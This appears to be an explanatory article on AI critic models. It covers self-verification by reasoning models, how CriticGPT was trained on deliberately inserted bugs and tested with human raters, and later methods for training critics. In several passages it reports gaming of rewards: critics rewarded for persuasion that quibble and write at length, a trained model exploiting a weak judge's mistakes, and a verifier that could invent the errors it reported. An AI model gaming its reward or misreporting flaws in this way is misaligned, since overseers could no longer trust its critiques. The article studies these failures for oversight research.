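### Can reasoning models check their own answers?

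Measurements since 2024 differ on how much a model gains by checking its own work. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the gains on school mathematics problems were small and uneven. When older Qwen models chose among their own answers in a knockout tournament, the 32-billion-parameter version lost about one percentage point of accuracy, and the 72-billion-parameter version gained 6.4. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports a more consistent advantage, with models usually better at choosing among answers than at producing them.

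Much of this advantage seems to disappear for models trained to reason at length. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from checking as the share of correct answers among those a model accepted, minus the share of correct answers before any checking. The reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained very little from checking their own answers and more from checking other models' answers, especially those from a different family.

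The likely explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older model families. The small gap therefore partly reflects better generation, because the model catches some errors before finishing its answer. But stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models, and a second check cannot remove a mistake the model repeats while checking.

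The type of problem matters too. Models gained more from checking answers to 3-SAT, Sudoku and mathematics problems than from checking answers to factual questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

Other studies find the same weakness in some models but not all. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, four models were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models', while two smaller models were better at finding their own. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They reduced the problem by rewarding the model for admitting its errors.

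A more recent model did well at recognising its own failures. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and then judged whether the robot's actions had achieved their aim. People had marked 264 of the actions as failures, and GPT-6 Astra called only 19 of these successes, fewer than any other critic in the study. Its overall accuracy was 79.25%, close to the 78.25% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it may have caught more failures partly because it was stricter in general. The comparison gives no sign that GPT-6 Astra was lenient towards its own actions.

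### A correct verdict with the wrong reason

Several of these later studies test whether a model that gives the right verdict can also identify the flaw, and their results largely match the earlier pattern. None of them repeats the 2022 comparison, in which a person checks the critiques and chooses an answer.

Models find it far easier to tell whether an AI agent has failed at a long task than to find the step where it went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models could find that step. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 named the exact step only 21.9% of the time, though it came within three steps 48.7% of the time. A critique that pointed to roughly the right place would give a rater some help, but the rater would still have to find the mistake.

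With shorter answers, results vary widely between models. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of answers, one of which contained a planted error. When the models chose the better answer on a difficult subset, their explanations identified the relevant problem between 44% and 92% of the time. The samples were so small that the lowest-scoring model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 78%, and the researchers treat this measure as exploratory.

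Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the reasons models and human experts gave for preferring one answer to another. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer, partly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini made the same choice. o3 counted the characters and noticed the missing name, while o3-mini praised the emoji and the second answer's description of itself as "Under 100 Characters".

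The best of 19 models gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. This probably understates how many real flaws the models could explain, because each could give only a fixed number of reasons and got no credit for valid reasons the experts hadn't mentioned. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is harder to dismiss. They chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons.

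A rater also cannot count on the explanation to reveal that a verdict is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people read only the reasons models gave for mistaken verdicts and tried to infer each verdict. They identified the model's wrong verdict in 87% of cases and would have reached the correct one in only 2%. The explanations supported the mistakes and showed little sign of knowledge that the models had failed to use.

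These results suggest that rewarding a model for correct verdicts will not reliably teach it to explain them. Shao and colleagues found this problem when training their proof verifier, which could receive full reward for predicting an expert's score even if it invented the errors it reported. They trained another model to check the reported errors and made its assessment part of the reward. The average quality of the verifier's comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. The model that helped set the reward also graded the comments, so some of the rise may reflect that model's preferences.

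Wang and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone made a model's reasons less like the experts'. When they gave a high reward only if both the verdict and the reasons matched, the model produced 37% of the experts' reasons, up from 25%.

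## How was CriticGPT trained to find bugs in code?

To train CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, McAleese and colleagues paid raters to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The same raters then judged critiques of that code. This let the researchers reward the critic for finding real flaws because, as OpenAI explains, people can easily tell whether a critique has caught a bug they have just inserted.

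The programs came from tasks that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The researchers selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. The answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, perhaps 30 to 40 lines of code.

### Inserting the bugs

McAleese and colleagues call inserting bugs "tampering." A rater edits the code to introduce a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. For example, suppose ChatGPT had written the file function from the opening example safely, with `commonpath`. A rater could have replaced that check with `startswith()` and noted that the function opens files in `/safedir_private`.

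The rater also had to show that the bug was hard to find. An existing critic reviewed the altered code three times and had to miss the bug at least once. This requirement is mild, because a bug that the critic catches with probability p on each try passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug caught half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one caught 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time. The rule therefore removes mainly the easy bugs. It also favours code on which some critiques catch the bug and others miss it, which gives raters a clear difference to judge.

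The researchers did not strictly enforce the rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for themselves and for the critics. They replaced the critic twice during the work, so many of the bugs in the training data were chosen to get past ChatGPT, and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

Tampering is laborious, and the researchers could instead have collected critiques of ChatGPT's unmodified code, but they expected several problems. Many answers contain no serious bug, so there is little for a good critique to point out. Raters may be unable to verify an obscure claim and may not notice an important omission, so they may choose the critique whose style they prefer.

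### Rating the critiques

After tampering with a program, the rater compared four critiques of it. Three came from models, and the fourth consisted of the rater's own description of the bug. The form asked for a score from 1 to 7 on each of these questions:

| Question about the critique | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
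| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed some | Mentioned all |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one hallucinated bug? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | The worst | The best |

Raters who had inserted several bugs answered the known-bug question separately for each one. They also explained their scores in writing, and a more experienced person reviewed a random sample of each rater's tasks, typically 14%. Raters tended to score their own descriptions higher than other raters did, but they sometimes marked a model's critique as more helpful than their own.

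The reward model learned only from the overall rankings. Raters were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks, but each rater had to decide how to weigh a missed bug against a false alarm. CriticGPT's preference for one kind of mistake over the other therefore began with these individual judgments.

Raters judged critiques more consistently when they knew about a specific bug in the code. They agreed more often about whether a critique had caught that bug than about nitpicks or comprehensiveness. Two raters comparing the overall quality of the same pair of critiques often disagreed when the code was an ordinary low-rated answer from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed significantly more often when the code contained an inserted bug and they had a description of it.

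The description only helps the rater check claims about the bug it describes. If a critique catches the `startswith()` flaw and adds an obscure complaint about error handling, the rater can confirm the flaw at once but has to investigate the complaint from scratch. A plausible hallucinated bug can therefore still earn a good rating when it appears next to a correct finding.

### From ratings to a trained critic

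The researchers collected data over several months and merged the results from many versions and sizes of model into one training set. The rest of the procedure was standard RLHF. They trained the reward model on all the critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary comparison data as their computing resources allowed. They then trained the critic against this reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes outputs more likely when they score better than expected, while limiting how much the model changes in one step. During this stage, the critic received only requests for critiques.

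The 2022 critic learned by imitating raters. CriticGPT was trained with RLHF, which only requires raters to recognise the better critique. The critic can therefore surpass them, and CriticGPT did catch more inserted bugs than raters working alone. The code it reviewed came from real ChatGPT tasks, which were harder and more realistic than the summaries used in 2022. But a critic trained with RLHF can also learn whatever the reward model overrates, such as a confident tone.

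Most of the training data came from tampered code. To test whether this mattered, McAleese and colleagues trained other critics only on comparisons of unmodified code, and these did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that raters' disagreements about unmodified code made the reward model worse. Unmodified code also contains fewer serious bugs, which could also explain the result, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations. The evidence is weaker than for their main results because GPT-4, rather than people, scored these critics.

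Inserted bugs were more severe on average than ChatGPT's natural bugs, and harder for people to spot. This comparison may make natural bugs look easier to spot than they are, because the researchers collected only those that a rater had already caught. Mistakes by ChatGPT that nobody noticed could not appear in either collection. The choice of bugs also affected what CriticGPT learned to report, and after reinforcement learning it left out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

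### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious, so its critiques were precise but left out real bugs. McAleese and colleagues developed Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) to produce longer critiques without retraining the model. It makes use of the format of the critiques, in which the critic quotes a passage of code and then comments on it. The search has five steps:

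1. Add the characters that open a quotation, so that the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. Sample n = 4 continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best k = 2.
3. Remove the end marker from each of these two, along with the last paragraph if it quotes no code. Open another quotation and sample four continuations of each.
4. Keep the best two again and continue in the same way until there have been d = 4 rounds of sampling.
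5. From all the critiques produced in all the rounds, choose the one with the highest value of:

reward score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

The first round produces four critiques. Each of the other three rounds extends two critiques in four ways, producing eight. The total is 4 + 3 × 8 = 28, which matches the general formula n × (k × (d − 1) + 1) = 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28.

The length modifier sets how much of the reward score the search will give up for one more highlighted passage. Suppose that the 28 critiques include these three, with invented scores:

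| Critique | Highlighted passages | Reward score | Total with modifier 0.1 | Total with modifier 0.3 | Total with modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2.0 | **2.2** | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | **2.9** | 3.7 |
| Long | 6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 | **3.9** |

The medium critique has two more passages than the short one and scores 0.3 lower, a drop of 0.15 per passage, so it is the better choice when the modifier is above 0.15. The long critique adds two more passages that lower the score by 0.4 each, perhaps because the reward model rates them as nitpicks, so it is the best choice only when the modifier is above 0.4.

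The modifier affects only the last step, so OpenAI could change the length of the critiques without training a new critic. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlighted passages. In most of their results, "CriticGPT" means the version with four. They also applied the search to ordinary ChatGPT, using the same reward model. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive, but never as precise as CriticGPT's.

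FSBS may be less suitable for code with nothing wrong in it. Each of the 28 critiques starts with a forced quotation, so the critic always has to comment on something. The reward model's scores can be used to select the least bad comment, but the search can't return an empty critique.

### Letting models insert the bugs

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could take over the tampering, which might also produce bugs closer to models' real mistakes. Several later projects have tried this, and making the bugs realistic has been the hardest part.

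In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small model to play against each other on mathematics problems. One rewrites a correct step in a solution to include a subtle error, and the other, the critic, tries to catch it. The critic gains a point for catching the error and loses one for missing it, while the other model receives the opposite score. On ProcessBench, a test of reasoning errors that people have marked, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

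Another model, rather than a rater, checks whether the rewritten step is wrong by trying repeatedly to finish the solution. The step counts as an error if at least 75% of attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the rewritten one. This assumes that the researchers know the final answer. It also excludes errors that a solver can recover from, which a rater would also want to know about.

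A model rewarded for inserting difficult bugs may insert strange ones. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, had one model both insert bugs and repair them. It got better at repairing bugs from other models, but after some early progress it got worse at repairing human-written bugs. The researchers then mixed 900 reference bugs into the training and rewarded the model for inserting bugs that resembled them. The average repair rate was 7 percentage points higher than without these measures. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), by contrast, a model told only to insert bugs ended up making superficial one-line changes.

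Both projects trained models to repair code, so they provide only indirect evidence about critics. But a critic trained on unrealistic bugs would probably have a similar problem, because CriticGPT learned to ignore errors that were rare in its training data.

### Rewarding a critique for the revision it leads to

CriticGPT also needed people to compare the critiques. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced these human comparisons with automatic tests in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic comments on a program, a second model revises it, and the critic receives a reward if the revision passes the tests. The second model does not change during training, so any improvement must come from the critiques.

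The researchers first had the critic write critiques with the test results in view, and trained it to write the same critiques without them. This alone hardly helped, because the critiques spoiled almost as many correct programs as they repaired. Reinforcement learning made the difference. PPO proved unstable, since it relies on a second network to estimate how good each critique is, and those estimates were noisy. The researchers switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several critiques of the same program and compares their rewards:

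advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely. If every critique in a group leads to a correct program, or none does, the group has no effect on training. The second model solved 7.88% of a set of difficult programming problems on the first attempt, 11.76% after one critique, and 15.15% after three rounds of critique and revision.

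The method requires tests for every training problem, and it assumes that a critique is good if it helps a model revise a program. That assumption is doubtful when the critique is meant for a human rater, because a critic could solve the problem itself, dictate the solution, misdescribe what was wrong with the original program, and still receive the full reward. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) avoids tests by rewarding critiques that lead to revised answers preferred over others, but someone then has to judge the revised answers, which may be as hard as judging the original ones.

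*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found another weakness in rewards based on revisions. Rewarding the critic for a correct final answer made it too cautious, so it preserved answers that were already right but corrected few wrong ones. A reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, and only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, made the critic too aggressive, and it turned more right answers into wrong ones. In both cases, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

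One method first trains the critic to say whether an answer is correct, then rewards successful revisions as well as correct verdicts. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines the two rewards. Both methods assume that the correct answers are known during training.

A reward based on tests can even teach a model to change code that has no bugs. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair code, using only buggy programs and rewarding any repair that passed the tests. They then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. The smallest model left 30.6% of these unchanged before training, but only 19.3% afterwards. With an added reward for changing only the lines that needed it, the model left 48% unchanged. CriticGPT was also trained mostly on code with inserted bugs, but its raters could mark down a critique for false alarms.

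### Rewarding evidence, expert agreement or persuasion

A critic can also be asked to prove that a bug is real. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called ARBITER to judge solutions to competitive-programming problems and supply an input on which a faulty program fails. For a faulty program, the reward is divided up as follows:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
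| Says that the program is faulty | 0.05 |
| Writes test-generating code that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces an input that the problem allows | 0.10 |
| Produces an input that breaks the program | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

The researchers gave the verdict only a small part of the reward because, in a trial that rewarded only the verdict, the model almost stopped testing programs. Since 85% of the programs in the training data were faulty, it could do well by guessing. With the divided reward, the share of faulty programs it broke rose from 40.61% before training to 62.67%.

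A failing input is easier to check than a written claim because a rater can run it and see the result. But ARBITER gets no reward for an accurate explanation, so it may find an input that breaks a program and still misdescribe the cause. Training also requires a correct solution to compare against and a program that checks whether each input is allowed. When a program is correct, the model can only report that it found no failing input, and it gets the same reward whether it searched carefully or guessed.

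*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a reward that directly discourages false alarms. A program creates the bugs by changing correct code in one place, for example by swapping a comparison. The model earns 0.3 for calling a program correct, whether or not it is, r for a counterexample that works, and nothing for one that fails. Reporting a bug therefore gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of success multiplied by r is greater than 0.3. When r is 1, the model should report a bug only if it has more than a 30% chance of demonstrating it.

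Mathematical proofs in ordinary language cannot be run like programs, so critics of proofs have to learn from expert judgment. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to CriticGPT's use of known bugs. Experts wrote about 2,000 detailed assessments of model-written proofs, marking the errors and separating fatal ones from easily repaired ones. Another model then rewarded the critic according to how well its analysis matched the experts'. Unlike inserted bugs, these errors occurred naturally, but the method assumes that the experts found them all, so a critic that noticed a real error they had missed could lose reward. Because most of the proofs were flawed, the researchers also added about 1,200 repaired proofs so that the critic would not learn to reject every proof.

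Shao and colleagues needed fewer expert assessments as training went on, and in the last two rounds their models labelled new proofs without human help. The verifier examined each proof many times, and further checks decided whether the problems it reported were real. A proof counted as correct if these checks confirmed no problems. This assumes that repeated attempts will catch any real flaw. The researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments.

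For reviews of proposed software changes, *Sphinx* (2026) replaces the expert's overall judgment with a checklist of points that a good review should cover. Longer reviews tend to satisfy more of the checklist, so the reward includes a penalty for length. FSBS also has to balance coverage against length, but it starts with a critic that says too little, so it rewards longer critiques.

All these methods require tests, known answers or expert assessments, at least to begin with. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic without them. The critic comments on a solution to a mathematics problem, a weaker model votes eight times on whether the solution is correct, and the critic's reward is the share of "incorrect" votes. This reward could in principle work for any task, but it rewards the critic for being persuasive whether or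 not the solution is wrong. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, and it had learned to quibble over ambiguities in the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length.

Kenton and colleagues also tried giving the critic the correct verdicts during training. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the weaker model of the truth.

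## How much did CriticGPT help the people who used it?

Raters who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews of buggy code than raters who worked alone. But critiques made no reliable difference when McAleese and colleagues asked raters to pick which of two programs was correct, a task closer to what RLHF requires of them.

The reviews covered two sets of Python programs with known bugs. One set contained inserted bugs, in programs kept out of the training data. The other contained detected bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes. A rater doing ordinary labelling work had given each of these answers a low score and described a clear problem. Because every program was faulty, the tests could measure whether reviewers found a bug, but not how often critiques led them to reject correct code.

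The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and came from the pool of raters who label ChatGPT's training data. They spent about fifty minutes on each critique, and could run the code, consult reference manuals or decline a task. They declined 4% of tasks, mostly because the text was not in English or the task was broken.

To assist raters, the researchers filled in the review form with the critic's comments beforehand. Raters could keep, delete or reword these comments and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often reworded or added them. A comment stayed in the review unless the rater deleted it, so a rater who did nothing would have submitted the critic's review unchanged. In the 2022 experiment with summaries, a suggestion entered the review only if the rater clicked on it.

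Raters then compared four critiques of the same program, none of them their own, without knowing whether a person, a model or both had written each one. They saw a description of the known bug and used the same questions as in CriticGPT's training.

### What the 60% figure means

On detected bugs, the raters' overall scores gave these results:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
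|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unassisted person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% |
| Assisted person against an unassisted person | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no difference. McAleese and colleagues published 69% intervals, which extend about one standard error to either side. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but still above 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three leads.

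A win rate of 60% means that raters preferred the assisted person's critique in about three out of five comparisons. It doesn't measure how much better the critique was. A reviewer whose critiques were always slightly better would win 100% of the time, while one whose critiques were far better in six cases out of ten and slightly worse in the rest would win 60%.

OpenAI announced that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is how often a rater preferred a critique written with CriticGPT's help to one written without it. It doesn't measure how many bugs people found or how accurately they rated the code. heise online's *CriticGPT*, a news report on the announcement, misstated the result as people performing "60 percent better".

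### The larger lead on inserted bugs

On inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than unassisted people did, and so did ChatGPT when only prompted for a critique.

McAleese and colleagues plot such results on the Elo scale, best known from chess. It converts score differences into probabilities the same way a reward model does, but is scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On this scale, the 62.8% win rate on detected bugs is a lead of about 91 points, and a win rate of 80% is a lead of about 241. The critic's advantage over people was therefore much larger on the kind of bug that dominated its training data.

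After reading the human critiques, the researchers thought people did so badly mainly because they made fewer comments when working alone. People also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. McAleese and colleagues are sure that some people could outperform the models. The raters were typical of the people whose judgments go into ChatGPT's training, rather than the best available reviewers.

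To see how much the special training helped, the researchers compared critics of different sizes, all from the GPT-4 family. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, with or without the training. Extending the trend for ordinary ChatGPT suggested that it would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute (the computation used for a model's initial training on text) to match CriticGPT used without the search for longer critiques. The researchers call this extrapolation naive because it runs far beyond the models they tested.

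Jan Leike, one of the researchers, discussed the estimate in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, after moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. He cautioned that the test bugs were the same kind as those in the critic's training data, so "of course, they're gonna do well".

The results on detected bugs support his caution. On these naturally occurring mistakes, CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, so the factor of 30 in compute applies only to inserted bugs. This was partly because the production version of ChatGPT had received more training. When the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of data and compute, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on detected bugs, which shows that its special training also helped with natural mistakes.

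### What did the people contribute?

On detected bugs, assisted people wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than unassisted people, meaning they left out fewer clear and severe problems. This shows that the critic helped, but not that the assisted people added anything themselves, because someone who submitted the critic's comments unchanged would probably also have beaten an unassisted reviewer.

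People assisted by CriticGPT wrote critiques that were no more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote alone, but that contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. They deleted comments more often than they added them, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments while keeping enough good ones for the critiques to stay as comprehensive.

McAleese and colleagues also compared people using CriticGPT with CriticGPT alone at each of its length settings. The people using it did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting, making fewer false or trivial claims for a given level of comprehensiveness. They must therefore have recognised some bad comments that the reward model had let through.

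It is less clear whether this filtering made the critiques better overall. Raters preferred critiques from CriticGPT alone to those from unassisted people in 62.8% of comparisons, and preferred critiques from people assisted by CriticGPT in 60.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding a person to CriticGPT apparently did not make raters like the critiques more.

However, the overall scores may understate the value of the filtering. As in CriticGPT's training, the description of the known bug did not help raters identify hallucinated bugs, so they may often have failed to penalize critiques that contained them.

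### Answers that a rater had called flawless

The researchers also tried CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code, the only subject of CriticGPT's special training. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another rater reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the rater confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

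The 24% refers to answers that the critic had picked out as suspicious, while the 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made raters four times as good at finding hidden flaws. A critic that was at all good at picking out flawed answers would produce such a difference even if its comments didn't help the raters.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 "flawless" answers have a serious flaw. The critic flags 25 of the 100, including 6 of the flawed ones, and raters confirm all 6, or 24% of the flagged answers. Without critiques, second raters read all 100 answers and also find 6 of the flawed ones, or 6%. Both methods find the same number of flawed answers in this invented example, but with the critic, people have to reread only 25 answers instead of 100.

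Seeing the critiques may also have made raters easier to convince that something was wrong. To separate the effects, the researchers would have had to show the flagged answers to other raters without the critiques.

The result is still useful as a test of how well the critic picks out answers that need a second check. It found hundreds of errors that had already passed one human check, and about a quarter of the answers it flagged deserved a substantially lower rating. When the researchers started with the critiques that their reward model scored highest, they were more likely to find a real problem and saw a lower rate of hallucinated ones.

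### Choosing the program that works

A thorough critique is useful for RLHF only if it leads to a better rating. McAleese and colleagues tested this with competitive-programming problems, where tests can show whether a program is correct. They gave raters from the same pool two ChatGPT solutions to a problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked which was correct. The raters had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Some of them saw a model's critique of each solution.

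The researchers describe the results as "broadly negative". Raters with critiques did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raters' accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder, and critiques did not prevent the fall.

Leike called this experiment "the real test" and its result a "resounding 'maybe'". The experiment deserves more weight than its place in the paper's appendix suggests, because it used software tests to determine which program was correct, while the other measurements depend on what raters thought of a critique. The task also resembles the comparisons used in RLHF. Saunders and colleagues had found much the same result when raters chose between summaries.

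A non-significant result is weak evidence that critiques have no effect, because this kind of experiment needs many judgments to detect a modest one. Suppose critiques raised accuracy from 60% to 65%. By the standard formula, an experiment would need about 1,500 judgments with critiques and another 1,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 20 minutes each, that is around 1,000 hours of work. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the experiment gives no good reason to assume one.

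McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic failed because the solutions had taken far more computation than the critiques. When ChatGPT could solve a problem on the first try, raters could usually tell the two programs apart without help. For problems that were hard for people, the researchers had to sample many solutions until one passed. They sampled only one critique of each program, and the critic could not spot the bugs.

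If a model solves a problem only once in 100 attempts, for example, it probably doesn't understand the problem well. A critic of similar ability then has one attempt to explain why a particular solution fails. Judging a solution may be easier than producing one, but it would have to be much easier for the critic to succeed here. The researchers did not test whether more computation would have helped the critic.

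The conditions also differed from those of the main experiments. The critic was an early version about the size of GPT-4, without the search for longer critiques. Raters had less than half the usual time and could not confirm a reported bug by running code, as a rater could with the `/safedir` function. The result is therefore a poor guide to what happens when raters have ordinary tasks and tools.

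More recent work with AI judges supports the researchers' explanation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to 976 competitive-programming problems. The judge saw the solution and the stronger model's arguments for it, with or without a critic's assessment. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

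A 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 critic raised the score by 14 points when a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was the judge, or by 7.3 with simpler instructions. Two other pairs of models showed no measurable gain. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. This rule is still a hypothesis, because it is based on five pairs of models, three tested on code and two on logic puzzles. The critic in OpenAI's experiment probably failed the first condition, because it could not find the bugs that the raters needed to know about.

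### Does training on assisted ratings produce a better model?

McAleese and colleagues say the ideal evaluation would be to collect one set of ratings with critiques and another without, train a model on each, and compare the code the two models write. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that if raters catch more bugs, the resulting model will be better.

They also give a reason why the assumption could be wrong. A critic may remove some human biases but give many raters the same new one. In the `/safedir` example, CriticGPT also objected that the function opens files only for reading, although the user had not asked for anything else. If the critic often raised this objection and raters often accepted it, the reward model would learn to favour code with features nobody wanted. The trained model could then be worse in this respect, even though each rater had caught more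 real bugs.

OpenAI said in its announcement that it was beginning to bring such critics into its labelling work. But no one seems to have published the comparison of two trained models.

The nearest later experiment with human raters stops at the reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same people label three similar sets of paired answers, with a different amount of help for each set. They added each set of labels to the training data of an existing reward model and measured how often the new model preferred the better answer on standard tests:

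| Help given to the raters | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new labels (the existing model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also model-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language-model assistants and a way to run code | 74.2 |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gain from the model-written notes could therefore come from the choice of examples. The 2.8-point gain from unaided labelling to full assistance is too large to explain that way, so helping raters can clearly improve a reward model.

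It is unclear how much of the gain came from AI, because the full procedure also required raters to look up facts and have code run, and they may have improved because they checked more carefully. None of the aids was a critic like CriticGPT. Liu and colleagues also warn that a reward model's score on the best-known test is a poor guide to how well models trained with it perform.

Researchers have been able to go further by replacing the human rater with a model. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers and critiques and kept the ones most likely to persuade the judge, as a lower-compute substitute for training. Adding a critic made the selected answers more accurate, but selecting for stronger critiques added little. They regard a positive result of this kind as necessary, but not sufficient, for showing that real training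 would work.

Kenton and colleagues did carry out the training, on mathematics problems and with a weaker model as judge. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% when the judge saw a critic's comments and at 72.6% when it did not. Training on the known correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Without the critic, accuracy declined after its peak because the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, while with the critic it stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who have no correct answers to compare against cannot tell when to stop training.

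This is the best evidence so far that critiques can improve the model that learns from the ratings, but it may not apply to a critic like CriticGPT. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic and the problem-solver together, so the critic could adapt as the solutions changed. Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one.

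## What do invented bugs and nitpicks cost, and what reduces them?

People who worked with CriticGPT deleted many of its comments, and the sample critiques that McAleese and colleagues published show why. In one, CriticGPT reviewed a programmer's two Python functions for encrypting and decrypting a string. It flagged the code for importing its encryption library, PyCryptodome, as `Crypto` instead of the "preferred" `Cryptodome`. It also flagged the code for discarding the authentication tag, which is used to check whether anyone has altered the encrypted message.

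McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of these comments describes a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. The comment about the tag is correct, because the decryption function never checks it. The comment about the name is probably the hallucinated one. The standard PyCryptodome package installs as `Crypto`, while `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate edition, so following the advice could produce code that doesn't run. But an older, insecure library also uses the name `Crypto`, which makes the comment hard to dismiss for a rater who doesn't know PyCryptodome.

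CriticGPT nitpicked another programmer's solution to the same task. It objected that the encryption function assumes its input is a string, although the user had asked for a function that encrypts a string. The next comment in the same critique usefully pointed out that the decryption function returns raw bytes instead of the original text.

A critic can also present a trivial matter as a serious one. CriticGPT objected that the `/safedir` function opens files only for reading, and warned that opening files "without a specific mode" could create vulnerabilities. The line does specify a mode, and read-only is the safer one. A rater can skip a complaint about variable names but has to investigate a security warning before dismissing it.

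### Why longer critiques contain more of both

Suppose each comment in a critique has a 10% chance of being invented and a 30% chance of catching a particular real bug, independently of the other comments. A critique with two comments then has a 19% chance of containing at least one invention and a 51% chance of catching the bug. With five comments, those chances rise to 41% and 83%. Comments in actual critiques are not independent, but McAleese and colleagues found a similar pattern across models, where those that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

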